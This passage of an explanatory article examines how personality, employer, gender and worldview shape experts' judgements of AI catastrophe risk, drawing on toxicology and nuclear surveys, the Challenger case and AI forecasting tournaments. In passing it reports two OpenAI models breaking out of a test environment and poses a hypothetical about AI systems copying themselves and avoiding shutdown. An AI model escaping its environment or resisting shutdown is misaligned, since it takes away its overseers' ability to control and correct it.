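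Fewer than 15% of each group scored 4 or more on a five-point scale of risk taking, and the alignment researchers showed particularly little enthusiasm for it. Both groups scored higher than the general population on neuroticism, openness, conscientiousness and extraversion, with the largest gap for neuroticism. AE Studio suggests that sensitivity to negative emotion and risk aversion may help draw people to these causes.

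The results fit the stereotype of the anxious safety researcher, but they are weak evidence for it. AE Studio gives no figure for the public on the risk-taking scale, so 15% could be normal. A score of 4 requires someone to agree, on average, with the statements about enjoying risk, and many people in any occupation would score lower. The scale is also a limited guide to behaviour, according to another study that used it, *General risk preference comes up short when predicting risk-taking frequency*.

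In a separate 2018 survey of effective altruists, men scored lower on neuroticism than men in the general population, contrary to AE Studio's finding. The two surveys used different questionnaires and were six years apart. Age may explain part of AE Studio's result, since most of the alignment researchers it surveyed were under 30, and younger people in Stein and colleagues' sample were slightly more neurotic (r = −0.13 between age and neuroticism).

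AE Studio recruited nearly all its survey respondents through posts on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. One reader who had abandoned the survey halfway thought it would mostly attract junior people with time to spare. AE Studio replied that about 80% of the alignment researchers had funding for their work and about 75% had done it for more than a year. Most of them were therefore not outsiders, but anxious or conscientious people may still have been more likely to finish the 15-minute questionnaire.

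A more basic problem is that the popular claim is about people who build AI and dismiss its danger, but AE Studio compared two communities in which concern about that danger is common. Alignment researchers could be cautious because all computer scientists are. To show that caution goes with concern, the survey would have needed to include researchers who work on making AI more capable. It also doesn't report respondents' estimates of the probability of catastrophe, so it can't show whether the more cautious alignment researchers gave higher estimates than the bolder ones.

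AE Studio used the survey to train a simple machine-learning model that predicted alignment researchers' opinions from their personality and moral values better than chance. More than 60% of the researchers favoured pausing or dramatically slowing AI, and the most useful predictor of that support was how highly they valued individual liberty. Appetite for risk may also have contributed, though it mattered less.

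Concern about AI also doesn't require a gloomy temperament. Leaders of alignment organisations were markedly more optimistic by nature than the other researchers in the sample. However, there were only about 22 of them (about 18% of the sample), and running an organisation may itself require optimism. Among effective altruists generally, the links between personality and the causes they prioritise are "only small", according to a comment on *EA survey personality traits in the EA community*.

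No published study appears to have measured both sensation seeking and views on catastrophic risk in AI researchers. The claim that people who build AI play down its danger because they are thrill-seekers is therefore an inference from other groups, such as founders, extreme athletes and members of the public, and the evidence on those groups is inconsistent. Few people who make the claim about a particular executive or scientist will have seen that person's answers to a personality test, and owning a fast car or making a risky investment is weak evidence of personality.

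Testing the claim would take a fairly large sample. A study needs about (2.8 ÷ r)² people to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of size r. Suppose the true correlation between risk tolerance and p(doom) is −0.2. Bagaïni and colleagues estimate the reliability of a typical self-report at 0.61 and that of a typical behavioural task at 0.25. Multiplying the true correlation by the square root of each reliability gives an expected correlation of about −0.16 with the self-report and −0.10 with the task. The study would therefore need about 320 researchers with the self-report or 780 with the task. AE Studio's sample of 125 would be too small for either, but AI Impacts surveyed enough researchers in 2023 for both.

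## Employer, gender and worldview in experts' judgements of other hazards

Risk researchers surveyed toxicologists and nuclear scientists more than twenty years before anyone surveyed AI researchers about extinction. Their results show how much judgements of risk can differ by employer, gender and outlook, even among people with similar training. For the space shuttle, we can also compare experts' estimates with what happened.

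### Toxicologists in industry and academia

In the best-known survey of toxicologists, published in 1992, Kraus, Malmfors and Slovic questioned 170 members of the US Society of Toxicology and 262 residents of Portland, Oregon. Toxicologists who worked in industry saw chemicals as more benign than those in universities and government did. *Intuitive Toxicology*, by Neil (formerly Kraus), Malmfors and Slovic, gives a shorter account of the survey.

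The gap was widest when a study had found evidence of harm. Kraus and colleagues asked whether we can be reasonably sure that a chemical will cause cancer in humans if there is evidence that it does in animals. Two later surveys repeated the question with 150 Canadian toxicologists (Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues, in *Intuitive Toxicology II*) and 312 British ones (Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues (1996), in *Evaluating Chemical Risks*). The table shows the share who agreed. The correlations are estimates that treat industry and academia as equal in size.

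| Survey | Industry | Academia | Government | Approximate r, industry and academia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 22% | 48.9% | 52.7% | 0.28 |
| Canada, 1993 | 42.1% | 58.3% | 56.4% | 0.16 |
| Britain, 1994 | 29.7% | 39.3% | 35.2% | 0.10 |

Employer explains about 8% of the variance in the first survey, 3% in the second and 1% in the third. Each of the two later gaps could be due to chance, since the Canadian gap would have had to reach about 20 points to be significant and the British gap about 13. But all three gaps are in the same direction, so there is probably a real difference. It is probably smaller than the American figures suggest, because striking first results often shrink when someone repeats the study.

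In Britain, 51.7% of industry toxicologists agreed that an animal's reaction to a chemical reliably predicts a human's, compared with 36.9% of academic ones. But when the question specified that the test had found cancer, agreement fell by 22 points in industry and rose slightly in academia. This looks like people doubting a method only when its results are bad for their employer. There is also a technical reason to doubt positive results, because some chemicals cause cancer in animals only at very high doses. Among all the British toxicologists, 85.5% thought animal studies overestimate the risk to humans for this kind of reason, and people who test products for a living may have the most experience of it.

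Academics also spent more time on research than industry staff, who had more experience of product testing. Women made up 38.1% of the British academics but only 22.9% of the industry staff, and women rated 27 of 29 hazards as more dangerous than men did. But the difference in the share of women can't explain much of the gap between employers. If women were 20 percentage points more likely than men to agree with the cancer question, a 15-point difference in the share of women would produce a gap of only three points.

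Individual toxicologists disagreed much more than these group differences would suggest. In Canada, Slovic and colleagues showed them results from four rodent studies of an unnamed chemical and asked how strong the evidence was that it caused cancer. Only eight people gave the same four verdicts as the majority of an official expert panel. Women tended to see stronger evidence in the data, as did people who saw a high risk in nuclear power. Together with two other answers, gender and the view of nuclear power explained 16% of the variance in how people read the studies. That is probably an overestimate, because the analysis picked the four best predictors from dozens of candidates. In Britain the best predictors were mostly different, such as years of experimental work.

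The Canadian toxicologists also tended to be either worried or relaxed about hazards in general. Those who rated nuclear power as a high risk were more likely to rate street drugs as a high risk too (r = 0.32), although the two have almost nothing in common. If AI researchers are similar, a person's p(doom) may partly reflect how dangerous they think the world is.

### Discipline, employer and gender in nuclear science

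Barke and Jenkins-Smith (1993), in *Politics and Scientific Expertise*, compared the views of 1,011 scientists and engineers, mainly on nuclear waste. Life scientists saw more risk in nuclear energy and its waste than physicists, chemists and engineers did, and they objected more strongly to imposing risks on people without their consent. Employer mattered independently of discipline. Scientists at universities or in state and local government saw more risk than business consultants and scientists at federal organisations or private research laboratories.

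These differences were statistically significant but may be small, because in a sample this large even a correlation of about 0.06 would be significant. The cause is also uncertain. A biologist may worry about radiation because of what they know about cells, or someone who already distrusts heavy industry may choose biology over engineering.

Jenkins-Smith, Espey and colleagues' earlier report on the survey, *Perceptions of Risk in the Management of Nuclear Wastes*, also covers other groups. The scientists were members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science in Colorado and New Mexico, and about 70% responded. Among them, 25% thought that permanent storage of nuclear waste posed "extreme" or "a lot of" risk, compared with 35% of members of business associations, 56% of the public and 69% of members of the Sierra Club, an environmental group. As with effective altruism,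 people may join such a group because they are worried or become worried after joining.

Political ideology was an important predictor of how risky nuclear waste seemed to state legislators, but not to the scientists. Rothman and Lichter (1987) argued in *Elite Ideology and Risk Perception in Nuclear Energy Policy* that some elite groups' fear of new technologies was partly a substitute for criticism of American society. That explanation may fit politicians better than scientists.

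In *Risk Perceptions of Men and Women Scientists* (1997), Barke, Jenkins-Smith and Slovic found that male scientists saw substantially less risk in nuclear technology than female scientists did. Neither scientific training nor attitudes to nature and technology explained the gap. Gender and discipline had separate effects that added together, so women in the life sciences tended to see the most risk and men in the physical sciences the least.

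### Engineers and managers on the space shuttle

None of these surveys shows which group was right. The physicist Richard Feynman had better evidence when he served on the commission that investigated the 1986 loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*. His *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* reports that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from roughly 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher figures and managers the lowest. At 1 in 100,000, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for almost 300 years and expected to lose one.

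The shuttle eventually flew 135 times, and two crews died. The probability of losing at least two shuttles in 135 flights would have been about one in a million if the managers had been right, and about 39% if the risk had been 1 in 100 per flight. The managers' estimate was therefore too low by a factor of around a thousand.

NASA officials could have known at the time that the risk was higher than they claimed. A safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, and Feynman thought a failure rate of 1 in 50 was reasonable for mature designs. The officials replied that a crewed vehicle was different. They also treated earlier successful flights as evidence of safety, even when hot gas had eroded the rubber seals that later failed on *Challenger*. But the shuttle had flown only 24 times before the accident, and even if each flight had a 1 in 100 chance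 of disaster, the probability of 24 safe flights in a row would be 79%.

Feynman offers two explanations for the managers' figure. They may have exaggerated to keep government money coming, or they may have believed it because they communicated so badly with their engineers. A manager's job affects both their incentives and the information they receive.

The estimates for the main engines fit the story of wise engineers and foolish managers less well.

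| Who gave the estimate | Chance of engine failure |
|---|---|
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, which built the engines | 1 in 10,000 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre | 1 in 300 |
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |
| An independent engineer advising NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |

The builders were far more confident than NASA's engineers or the outsider. Feynman gathered some of these views in informal interviews after the accident, when it was easier to be pessimistic. Investigators study organisations after disasters, so we hear less about managers whose confidence was justified. The case shows that a person's position can be associated with enormous errors, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

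### The white male effect

Gender differences in risk perception among the general public are at least as well documented as employer differences among experts. In *Gender, Race, and Perception of Environmental Health Risks*, Flynn, Slovic and Mertz (1994) interviewed 1,512 Americans by telephone and asked them to rate 25 hazards, from nuclear waste to suntanning, on a four-point scale. White men gave consistently lower ratings than white women, nonwhite men and nonwhite women, a pattern psychologists call the white male effect. The ratings of nonwhite men and nonwhite women barely differed.

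Being a white man correlated with lower average risk ratings (0.33 in absolute value). This accounts for 11% of the variance, more than employer explained in any of the toxicology surveys. The correlation hardly changed (0.31) when Flynn and colleagues controlled for education, income, politics, age and several other characteristics. Biology is an unlikely explanation, since it should also produce a gap between nonwhite men and women.

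Flynn and colleagues then asked whether all white men were a little calmer or some were much calmer. They removed white men one at a time, starting with those who gave the lowest ratings, until the average of those remaining matched everyone else's, which took 246 of the 616. Compared with the other respondents, these 246 were better educated, richer and more conservative, and 63% of them trusted the experts who run nuclear plants, compared with 40% of the others. They were also less inclined to let the public decide about such risks. Finucane and Slovic later attributed the effect to "about 30 percent of the white male sample", although 246 out of 616 is 40%. Their passage is quoted in *the white male* (2005), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog.

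But this method can't show that a distinct subgroup exists. Removing the lowest scorers from the lower-scoring group will eventually equalise the two averages, even if all white men rate risks lower by the same amount. A correlation of 0.33 means that white men's ratings averaged about 0.7 standard deviations below everyone else's. If ratings followed a bell curve and all white men's ratings were shifted down by that much, Flynn and colleagues would have had to remove about 44% of white men to equalise the averages, which is close to the 40% they removed.

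The comparison of attitudes has a similar problem. People who see little risk in nuclear power probably trust nuclear engineers whatever their race or gender, so the 246 white men with the lowest risk ratings would differ from a more worried group even if race and gender had no effect. The survey also included 124 women and nonwhite men whose ratings fell within the same low range. Comparing the 246 with those 124 would show whether the white men's attitudes differ from those of other people who see similarly little risk.

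The label "white male" may also be wrong. The nonwhite sample included only 15 Asian Americans. *Gender, Race, and Risk Perception* (Kahan, Braman and colleagues, 2005) reports that Finucane and colleagues (2000) found that Asian men resembled white men in their views of certain risks, and that Palmer (2003) found the same of Taiwanese American men's views of health and technology risks.

### Cultural cognition

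Kahan and colleagues explain the effect by people's ideas of a good society, which they place on two scales. One runs from hierarchy, where rank and social role decide who gets what, to egalitarianism. The other runs from individualism, where people fend for themselves, to solidarity. On this account, people readily believe an activity is dangerous if they already disapprove of it, and doubt the danger if their own standing depends on the activity. For example, a hierarchical, individualistic man respected for running a factory has a reason to dismiss claims that factories poison rivers, while an egalitarian who dislikes factory owners has a reason to accept them.

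A gender gap can appear even if most men and women agree. Suppose all white women and 60% of white men rate the risk from pollution at 7 out of 10, while the other 40% of white men, who are hierarchical individualists, rate it at 3. The men's average is 5.4, so they seem less worried as a group, although most of them gave the same rating as the women.

In a telephone survey of 1,800 Americans about environmental, gun and abortion risks, Kahan and colleagues found that gender and race influenced risk perception only in combination with particular worldviews. This is better evidence for a subgroup than Flynn and colleagues provide, because Kahan and colleagues sorted people by worldview instead of by how much risk they saw. It doesn't establish that threats to status are the cause. Someone who favours free markets may dismiss environmental dangers because recognising them would lead to regulation,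 even if they aren't anxious about their own status.

Other results are hard to reconcile with the claim that worldview explains everything. Satterfield, Mertz and Slovic (2004) tested whether feeling vulnerable and unfairly treated could account for gender and race differences in risk perception. Those feelings played a part, as Kahan and colleagues acknowledge, but gender and race still predicted risk perception after accounting for them. Sjoeberg (1998) objected more broadly in *Risk Perception* that most theories of perceived risk explain little of the variation between people.

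Among experts, the links between worldview and risk ratings are modest. In the Canadian survey, toxicologists who thought people in authority tend to abuse their power gave higher risk ratings (r = 0.25), as did those who thought more equality would solve problems (r = 0.20). These views explain about 6% and 4% of the variance in ratings, respectively.

### The certainty trough

Employer, gender and worldview don't measure how close a person is to the technology. In *The Certainty Trough*, MacKenzie (1998), a sociologist who had studied the guidance systems of nuclear missiles, proposed that uncertainty about a technology is high among the people who produce it, low among those who are committed to it but one step removed, and high again among outsiders who distrust it or favour an alternative. The middle group forms the trough on a graph of uncertainty against distance. MacKenzie argues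 that it is too simple to expect the people who know a technology best to trust it most and those who know it least to fear it.

The producers have seen the failed tests and awkward judgements behind a reliability figure, while a manager or user often sees only the figure. NASA's managers fit this description well, but Rocketdyne's engineers were much more confident than the engineers at Marshall even though they had built the engines. People who have spent years on a machine may know its faults but be too fond of it to judge them fairly.

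A trough is easy to miss in an ordinary survey. If a survey has equal numbers of producers, managers one step away from production, and outsiders, and their average uncertainty is 8, 2 and 8 out of 10, the correlation between distance and uncertainty is zero. Combining producers and managers under "industry" would give an average of 5 and hide the difference between them.

For AI, the producers would be the researchers who train and test frontier models. People one step away would include executives, product staff and academics who use such models without building them, and much of the public would be outsiders. The theory predicts that company researchers doubt their control over the models more than executives and academics do. Field and colleagues' interviews partly support this, because academics were more sceptical of an intelligence explosion than company researchers were. But Marks's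 impression that concern at Anthropic rises with seniority conflicts with it, and AI Impacts found no difference between industry and academia in the median probability of catastrophe.

It is also unclear what AI researchers would be uncertain about. Someone who trains models may be unsure whether the next one will obey instructions but quite sure that it will be more capable, while an academic may be unsure about both. The theory predicts who will be confident in a technology, but confidence that AI will work can make a person more afraid of it.

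### What carries over to AI

The toxicology surveys suggest that where trained experts work can shift their judgements but doesn't explain most of their disagreement. If AI follows the same pattern, correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between employer and perceived risk would be unsurprising, and researchers would need to ask about specific judgements as well as overall danger to find them. The direction is harder to predict, because a chemical company gains when people think its products are safe, whereas staff at an AI company may have incentives to play the danger down or to emphasise it.

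The findings on gender have so far applied less well to AI researchers. Among toxicologists and nuclear scientists, women saw more risk than men, but the University College London survey reported no such gap over existential risk among AI researchers. That survey may have missed a gap, because it asked for a single greatest worry, while the older surveys asked people to rate each hazard.

In *Trust, emotion, sex, politics, and science*, Slovic argues that values influence scientists' views most when they are working at the limits of their expertise. Toxicologists could argue over animal studies, and NASA had thousands of earlier rocket flights to learn from, but there are no past AI catastrophes to study. Since nobody has expertise in an event that has never happened, worldview might matter more for judgements about AI extinction than for judgements about chemicals. This is untested, because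 the large surveys of AI researchers didn't include Kahan's scales.

Feynman could check the engineers' and managers' estimates, which differed by a factor of a thousand, against the record of past rocket failures, and it showed that the managers were wrong. AI experts' estimates differ by at least as much, but nobody can yet check them this way because there have been no AI catastrophes to count. Years of using AI without a catastrophe are weak evidence of safety, for the same reason that 24 successful shuttle launches were. They are even weaker evidence if the danger comes from systems more capable than any that exist now.

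Near misses may be more useful evidence. Feynman thought that the eroded seals should have alarmed NASA because the designers had never meant them to erode, even though every earlier shuttle flight had returned safely. OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026 that two models had broken out of a test environment is similar evidence, because the developers did not intend that to happen. It can show that controls are failing, but not how likely such failures are to end in catastrophe.

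## Forecasting tournaments and the reasons people give

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, ran a tournament in which people forecast both the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 and what would happen in the next few years. We can compare the short-term forecasts with events. Participants who disagreed about AI also had several months to persuade each other.

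### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The tournament had 169 participants: 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, most of whom specialized in AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics or other threats to humanity. It ran from June to October 2022, just before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Participants first made forecasts alone, then in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, and then in mixed teams. Finally, they read another team's reasoning. They could revise their forecasts throughout and earn a bonus for persuasive explanations. The institute couldn't wait until 2100 to reward accuracy, so for distant questions it rewarded participants for accurately predicting each other's answers.

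The table shows the median estimates. The all-cause estimates come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. Extinction included a fall in the world's population to below 5,000, and a catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years.

| Outcome by 2100 | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
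| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |

Experts thought extinction from AI about eight times as likely as superforecasters did. Few participants, even the most active, changed their minds. Doubts about AGI don't explain the gap, because when the institute later told participants to assume that AGI would arrive by 2070, the median estimate for extinction was still 6% among experts and 1% among superforecasters. Despite the superforecasters' low estimates, both groups gave AI the largest share when they divided an imaginary extra $10,000 between existential risks. Across both groups combined, people who gave high estimates for AI tended to give high estimates for nuclear weapons and pandemics too, much as the Canadian toxicologists did with unrelated hazards.

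The experts weren't typical of their fields. Readers of the institute's announcement quoted figures from the full report showing that 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The gap between the groups therefore partly reflects the difference between effective altruists and other people. The experts also dropped out more often (51%, compared with 19% of the superforecasters), so those who stayed may have been unusually interested in existential risk.

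Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, argue that participants sought evidence that confirmed their views, which is easier when nobody will ever prove them embarrassingly wrong. Their evidence is that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future. These believers also overestimated how worried other participants were.

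The first of these patterns has a more charitable explanation. Someone who thinks AI becomes dangerous only when it surpasses people could agree with a sceptic about the next three years and disagree completely about the next eighty. The second pattern is better evidence of biased thinking, but it doesn't show that the sceptics were any more open to persuasion. Some participants blamed the format, which had them discuss complicated questions in comment threads with mostly anonymous strangers. One recalled often waiting more than a week for a reply.

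### What the short-range forecasts got wrong

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares the forecasts with what happened. For the AI questions, it gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual result.

| What happened | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
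|---|---|---|
| Score that AI reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions from many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated progress in AI, superforecasters by more than experts. Superforecasters also expected slower progress than experts in green technology, but there their forecasts were closer because progress was disappointing. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had predicted $4.50 and experts $3.50.

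Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both were far more accurate than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters were no more accurate than two simple rules: predicting no change and extending the current trend.

The institute also tested whether the more accurate participants gave higher or lower estimates of long-term risk, and the correlations were all close to zero. With at most 169 people, a correlation would have to be about 0.15 to be significant, so there could still be a weak link. The accuracy scores covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons and energy as well as AI, and someone might be good at predicting AI but bad at predicting the price of hydrogen.

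Being a superforecaster therefore predicted a low estimate of extinction risk, but accuracy within the tournament did not. The habits and contacts that superforecasters share may matter more than their skill. They form a fairly small community, often discuss forecasts with one another, and earned their reputation on questions that usually looked no more than two years ahead. One reader of the institute's announcement noted that some forecasters with excellent records, such as the team Samotsvety, give higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster. These examples are few and hand-picked, but they show that not all forecasters with good records have a low p(doom).

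Participants who were best at predicting other people's answers gave lower estimates of every risk. This is weak evidence that low estimates are more accurate, because doing well on this measure depends on knowing what the group thinks. Superforecasters did better than experts on it mainly because they were better at predicting other superforecasters' answers.

### Eight weeks of argument between 22 people

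In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were sceptical of AI risk and 11 who were concerned about it, to work out why they disagreed. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* describes how they spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing, partly on video calls. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The concerned participants were all experts, whom the institute found through the effective altruism community and staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. The median sceptic worked on the project for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31.

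| Median forecast | Concerned | Sceptical |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 25% | 0.10% |
| The same, at the end | 20% | 0.12% |
| AI better than people in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
| Severe harm to humanity from AI within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |
| Year in which AI replaces people as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |

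An existential catastrophe meant extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. This definition is narrower than the outcome in AI Impacts' question, which also covered permanent disempowerment, so the sceptics' 0.12% leaves out futures in which billions of people live on under AI control.

The groups moved about five percentage points closer, but the arguments may not be the reason. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said it was because politicians and the public had started paying attention to AI risk after OpenAI released GPT-4. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain why the gap remained so large. Field suggests that many sceptics don't know the safety literature, but that can't apply to people who spent 80 hours on it.

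The participants looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their estimates for 2100. A crux can be expected to narrow a disagreement only if the two sides disagree about its answer. Suppose Rosa puts the chance of catastrophe at 25% and Karl puts it at 1%. Rosa thinks there is an 80% chance that by 2030 testers will find AI systems that can copy themselves and avoid shutdown, and Karl thinks the chance is 20%.

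| | Rosa | Karl | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 25% | 1% | 24 points |
| If testers find these abilities | 27% | 3% | 24 points |
| If they don't | 17% | 0.5% | 16.5 points |

If an observer considers the two results equally likely, the average future gap is about 20 points, so resolving this crux would narrow the disagreement by 16%. If Rosa and Karl had agreed on how likely each result was, they would have expected no narrowing, because each person's current estimate is the average of the estimates they expect to hold later.

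A very similar question, whether METR or a comparable group would find dangerous abilities of this kind, was one of the best cruxes the participants found. Learning the answer would close only about 5% of the gap between a typical concerned participant and a sceptic, from 22.7 points to 21.5. Near-term economic effects and progress in many AI capabilities seemed even less useful. The two could therefore still disagree almost as much in 2030, even after seeing the same events.

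The two groups also wanted different evidence. Concerned participants would learn most from progress in alignment research, while sceptics cared more about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power in harmful ways. The escape of OpenAI's two models in July 2026 was arguably such a demonstration. Asking the same 11 sceptics for new estimates would show whether such events change their minds.

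Much of the remaining disagreement was about timing. Both groups expected very capable AI this century and saw a substantial chance of severe harm within a thousand years, but the sceptics expected people to remain in charge about 400 years longer than the concerned participants did. The sceptics started by assuming that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned participants started from the fact that humans had driven less intelligent species to extinction, and they put more trust in multi-step theoretical arguments.

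Social ties may also matter, since participants in both groups expected to change their estimates if their peers did. The institute thinks this is mostly because they would take a trusted peer's change of mind as a sign of new evidence, though they might also want to fit in. Either way, people who trust different peers could remain divided for a long time.

Personality is a more speculative explanation. Neither group took a personality test, but the sceptics spent more time on each question and were more likely to meet deadlines, so the institute suggests that they may be more conscientious. However, most of them were superforecasters, who had chosen forecasting as a serious hobby or job, and the concerned participants may have been busier.

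### Forecasts from 2025 and 2026

The institute has since set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, panelists rated how much AI will have affected society by 2040, on a ten-point scale where credit cards are a 7, electricity an 8 and agriculture a 9. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

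The gap between the two groups therefore halved in nine months, whereas months of argument in 2022 had produced very little convergence. Watching AI improve may persuade superforecasters more than debate does. But the scale measures AI's importance rather than its danger, and the panel and the tournament had different sets of participants.

On at least one measure, superforecasters on the panel no longer expect slower progress than experts. If AGI arrives this century, which both groups consider 80% likely, the median superforecaster expects it in 2047 and the median expert in 2050. To count as AGI, a system would have to outperform nine in ten professionals at nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost.

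The panel also forecast the longest software task, measured by the time a human expert needs, that AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened in April. By 8 May, METR had measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That was most of the predicted increase in under three weeks, so the median forecasts were probably too low.

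The panel forecast the risk of an AI catastrophe in May and June 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's probability that AI will cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant in 2030, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks.

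| Catastrophe caused by AI | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Rapid progress raises the expert's estimate for 2100 fivefold. By comparison, the concerned participants in the adversarial collaboration ended with an estimate more than 150 times the sceptics'. The two projects defined catastrophe differently, but disagreement about the speed of progress before 2030 seems far from enough to explain a gap that large.

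Superforecasters on the panel gave a 70% chance that by 2050 AI will cause a smaller disaster, with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. Experts gave 62% and the public 35%. Yet superforecasters were the most likely to expect AI to benefit the United States over the next 20 years (70%, compared with 58% of experts and 42% of the public).

The median expert on the panel also gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI model on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension came close to meeting the forecast's terms but didn't count, because Anthropic had already released both models.

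The people in these projects were mostly experts or practised forecasters. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, scored the 2025 predictions of a much more worried group. The 421 respondents came mainly through the AI Digest project's newsletter and social media posts. Three-quarters of them saw more than a 10% chance of extremely bad outcomes from machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, and half expected such machines by 2030.

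| Forecast for the end of 2025 | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research tasks | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified, real programming problems | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
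| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The crowd's forecasts were good on most of the technical tests, but they looked only one year ahead, while the tournament's participants had to look up to three. The crowd underestimated revenue by almost half and expected much more public concern than there was. Although its members were worried about AI, their median forecast gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk from chemical, biological and nuclear misuse to "high", which it did.

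Respondents who expected the machines later were slightly more accurate than those who expected them by 2030, but the difference wasn't significant. As in the tournament, people with different views of the long run were about equally accurate over a year or so.

### Reasons given on a podcast

Tournament forecasters must write down their reasons, which other people with opinions about AI rarely do. But several hundred of those other people have discussed AI on the Lex Fridman podcast, often for two or three hours. Koçak and colleagues' study of these interviews, revised in September 2026, now covers 491 episodes from April 2018 to March 2026.

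Two language models independently identified each speaker's conclusions about AI and the premises that supported them, and a third model combined the results. The models sorted the premises into claims about current facts, forecasts, causes, definitions and values. They found 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions about existential risk. Pairing every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one, except for 40 pairs from the same speaker, gives 9,182 pairs.

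In 82% of these pairs, one person could not consistently hold both conclusions. The figure was 37% for AI's effects on jobs and 26% for its effects on human relationships. Optimists and pessimists about extinction therefore mostly disagree about the same question, while people who argue about AI companions are often talking about different things.

The next table shows the root disagreements about extinction, which are those that would remain if the speakers settled their other differences. The two columns would match if speakers disagreed about each kind of premise in proportion to how often they used it.

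| Kind of premise | Share of root disagreements | Share of premises |
|---|---|---|
| Causes | 40% | 29% |
| Forecasts | 26% | 11% |
| Current facts | 19% | 39% |
| Values | 11% | 17% |
| Definitions | 4% | 5% |

Causes and forecasts make up two-thirds of the roots. The pessimists' most common argument was that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue goals that left no place for people. Optimists most often replied that there is no credible path to superintelligence soon. Some added that AI lacks the drives that animals evolved.

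The adversarial collaboration also found that the two sides disagreed mainly about what will happen. The podcast study found the same with many more people, but its 9,182 pairs make it look larger than it is. They all come from 193 conclusions, so one unusual argument can appear in about a hundred pairs. Koçak and colleagues accounted for this by repeatedly resampling the conclusions, and the excess of causes and forecasts remained.

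Values may also matter more than the table suggests. Speakers left 42% of their value premises unstated, so the models had to infer them. Guests may differ in risk tolerance, which may never come up in a conversation about whether AI is dangerous. Two doctoral students accepted 196 of 200 extracted arguments without reservation, but they checked the arguments against summaries written by language models, not against the original interviews.

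Pessimistic conclusions rested on slightly more premises than optimistic ones (5.85 compared with 5.47). Koçak and colleagues suggest that pessimists may have felt they had to argue their case more fully. The difference also fits the finding that concerned forecasters put more trust in arguments with several steps.

The study tested whether a speaker's profession and gender predicted their attitude, controlling for broad topic. The table converts its coefficients into odds ratios, which compare each group's odds of reaching a pessimistic or an optimistic conclusion, rather than a neutral one, with those of academics or men. A ratio of 1 means no difference.

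| Speakers | Compared with | Pessimistic, not neutral | Optimistic, not neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry leaders | Academics | 0.57 | 1.60 |
| Technical staff in industry | Academics | 0.45 | 1.12 |
| People in media and creative work | Academics | 2.61 | 1.71 |
| Women | Men | 0.53 | 0.93 |

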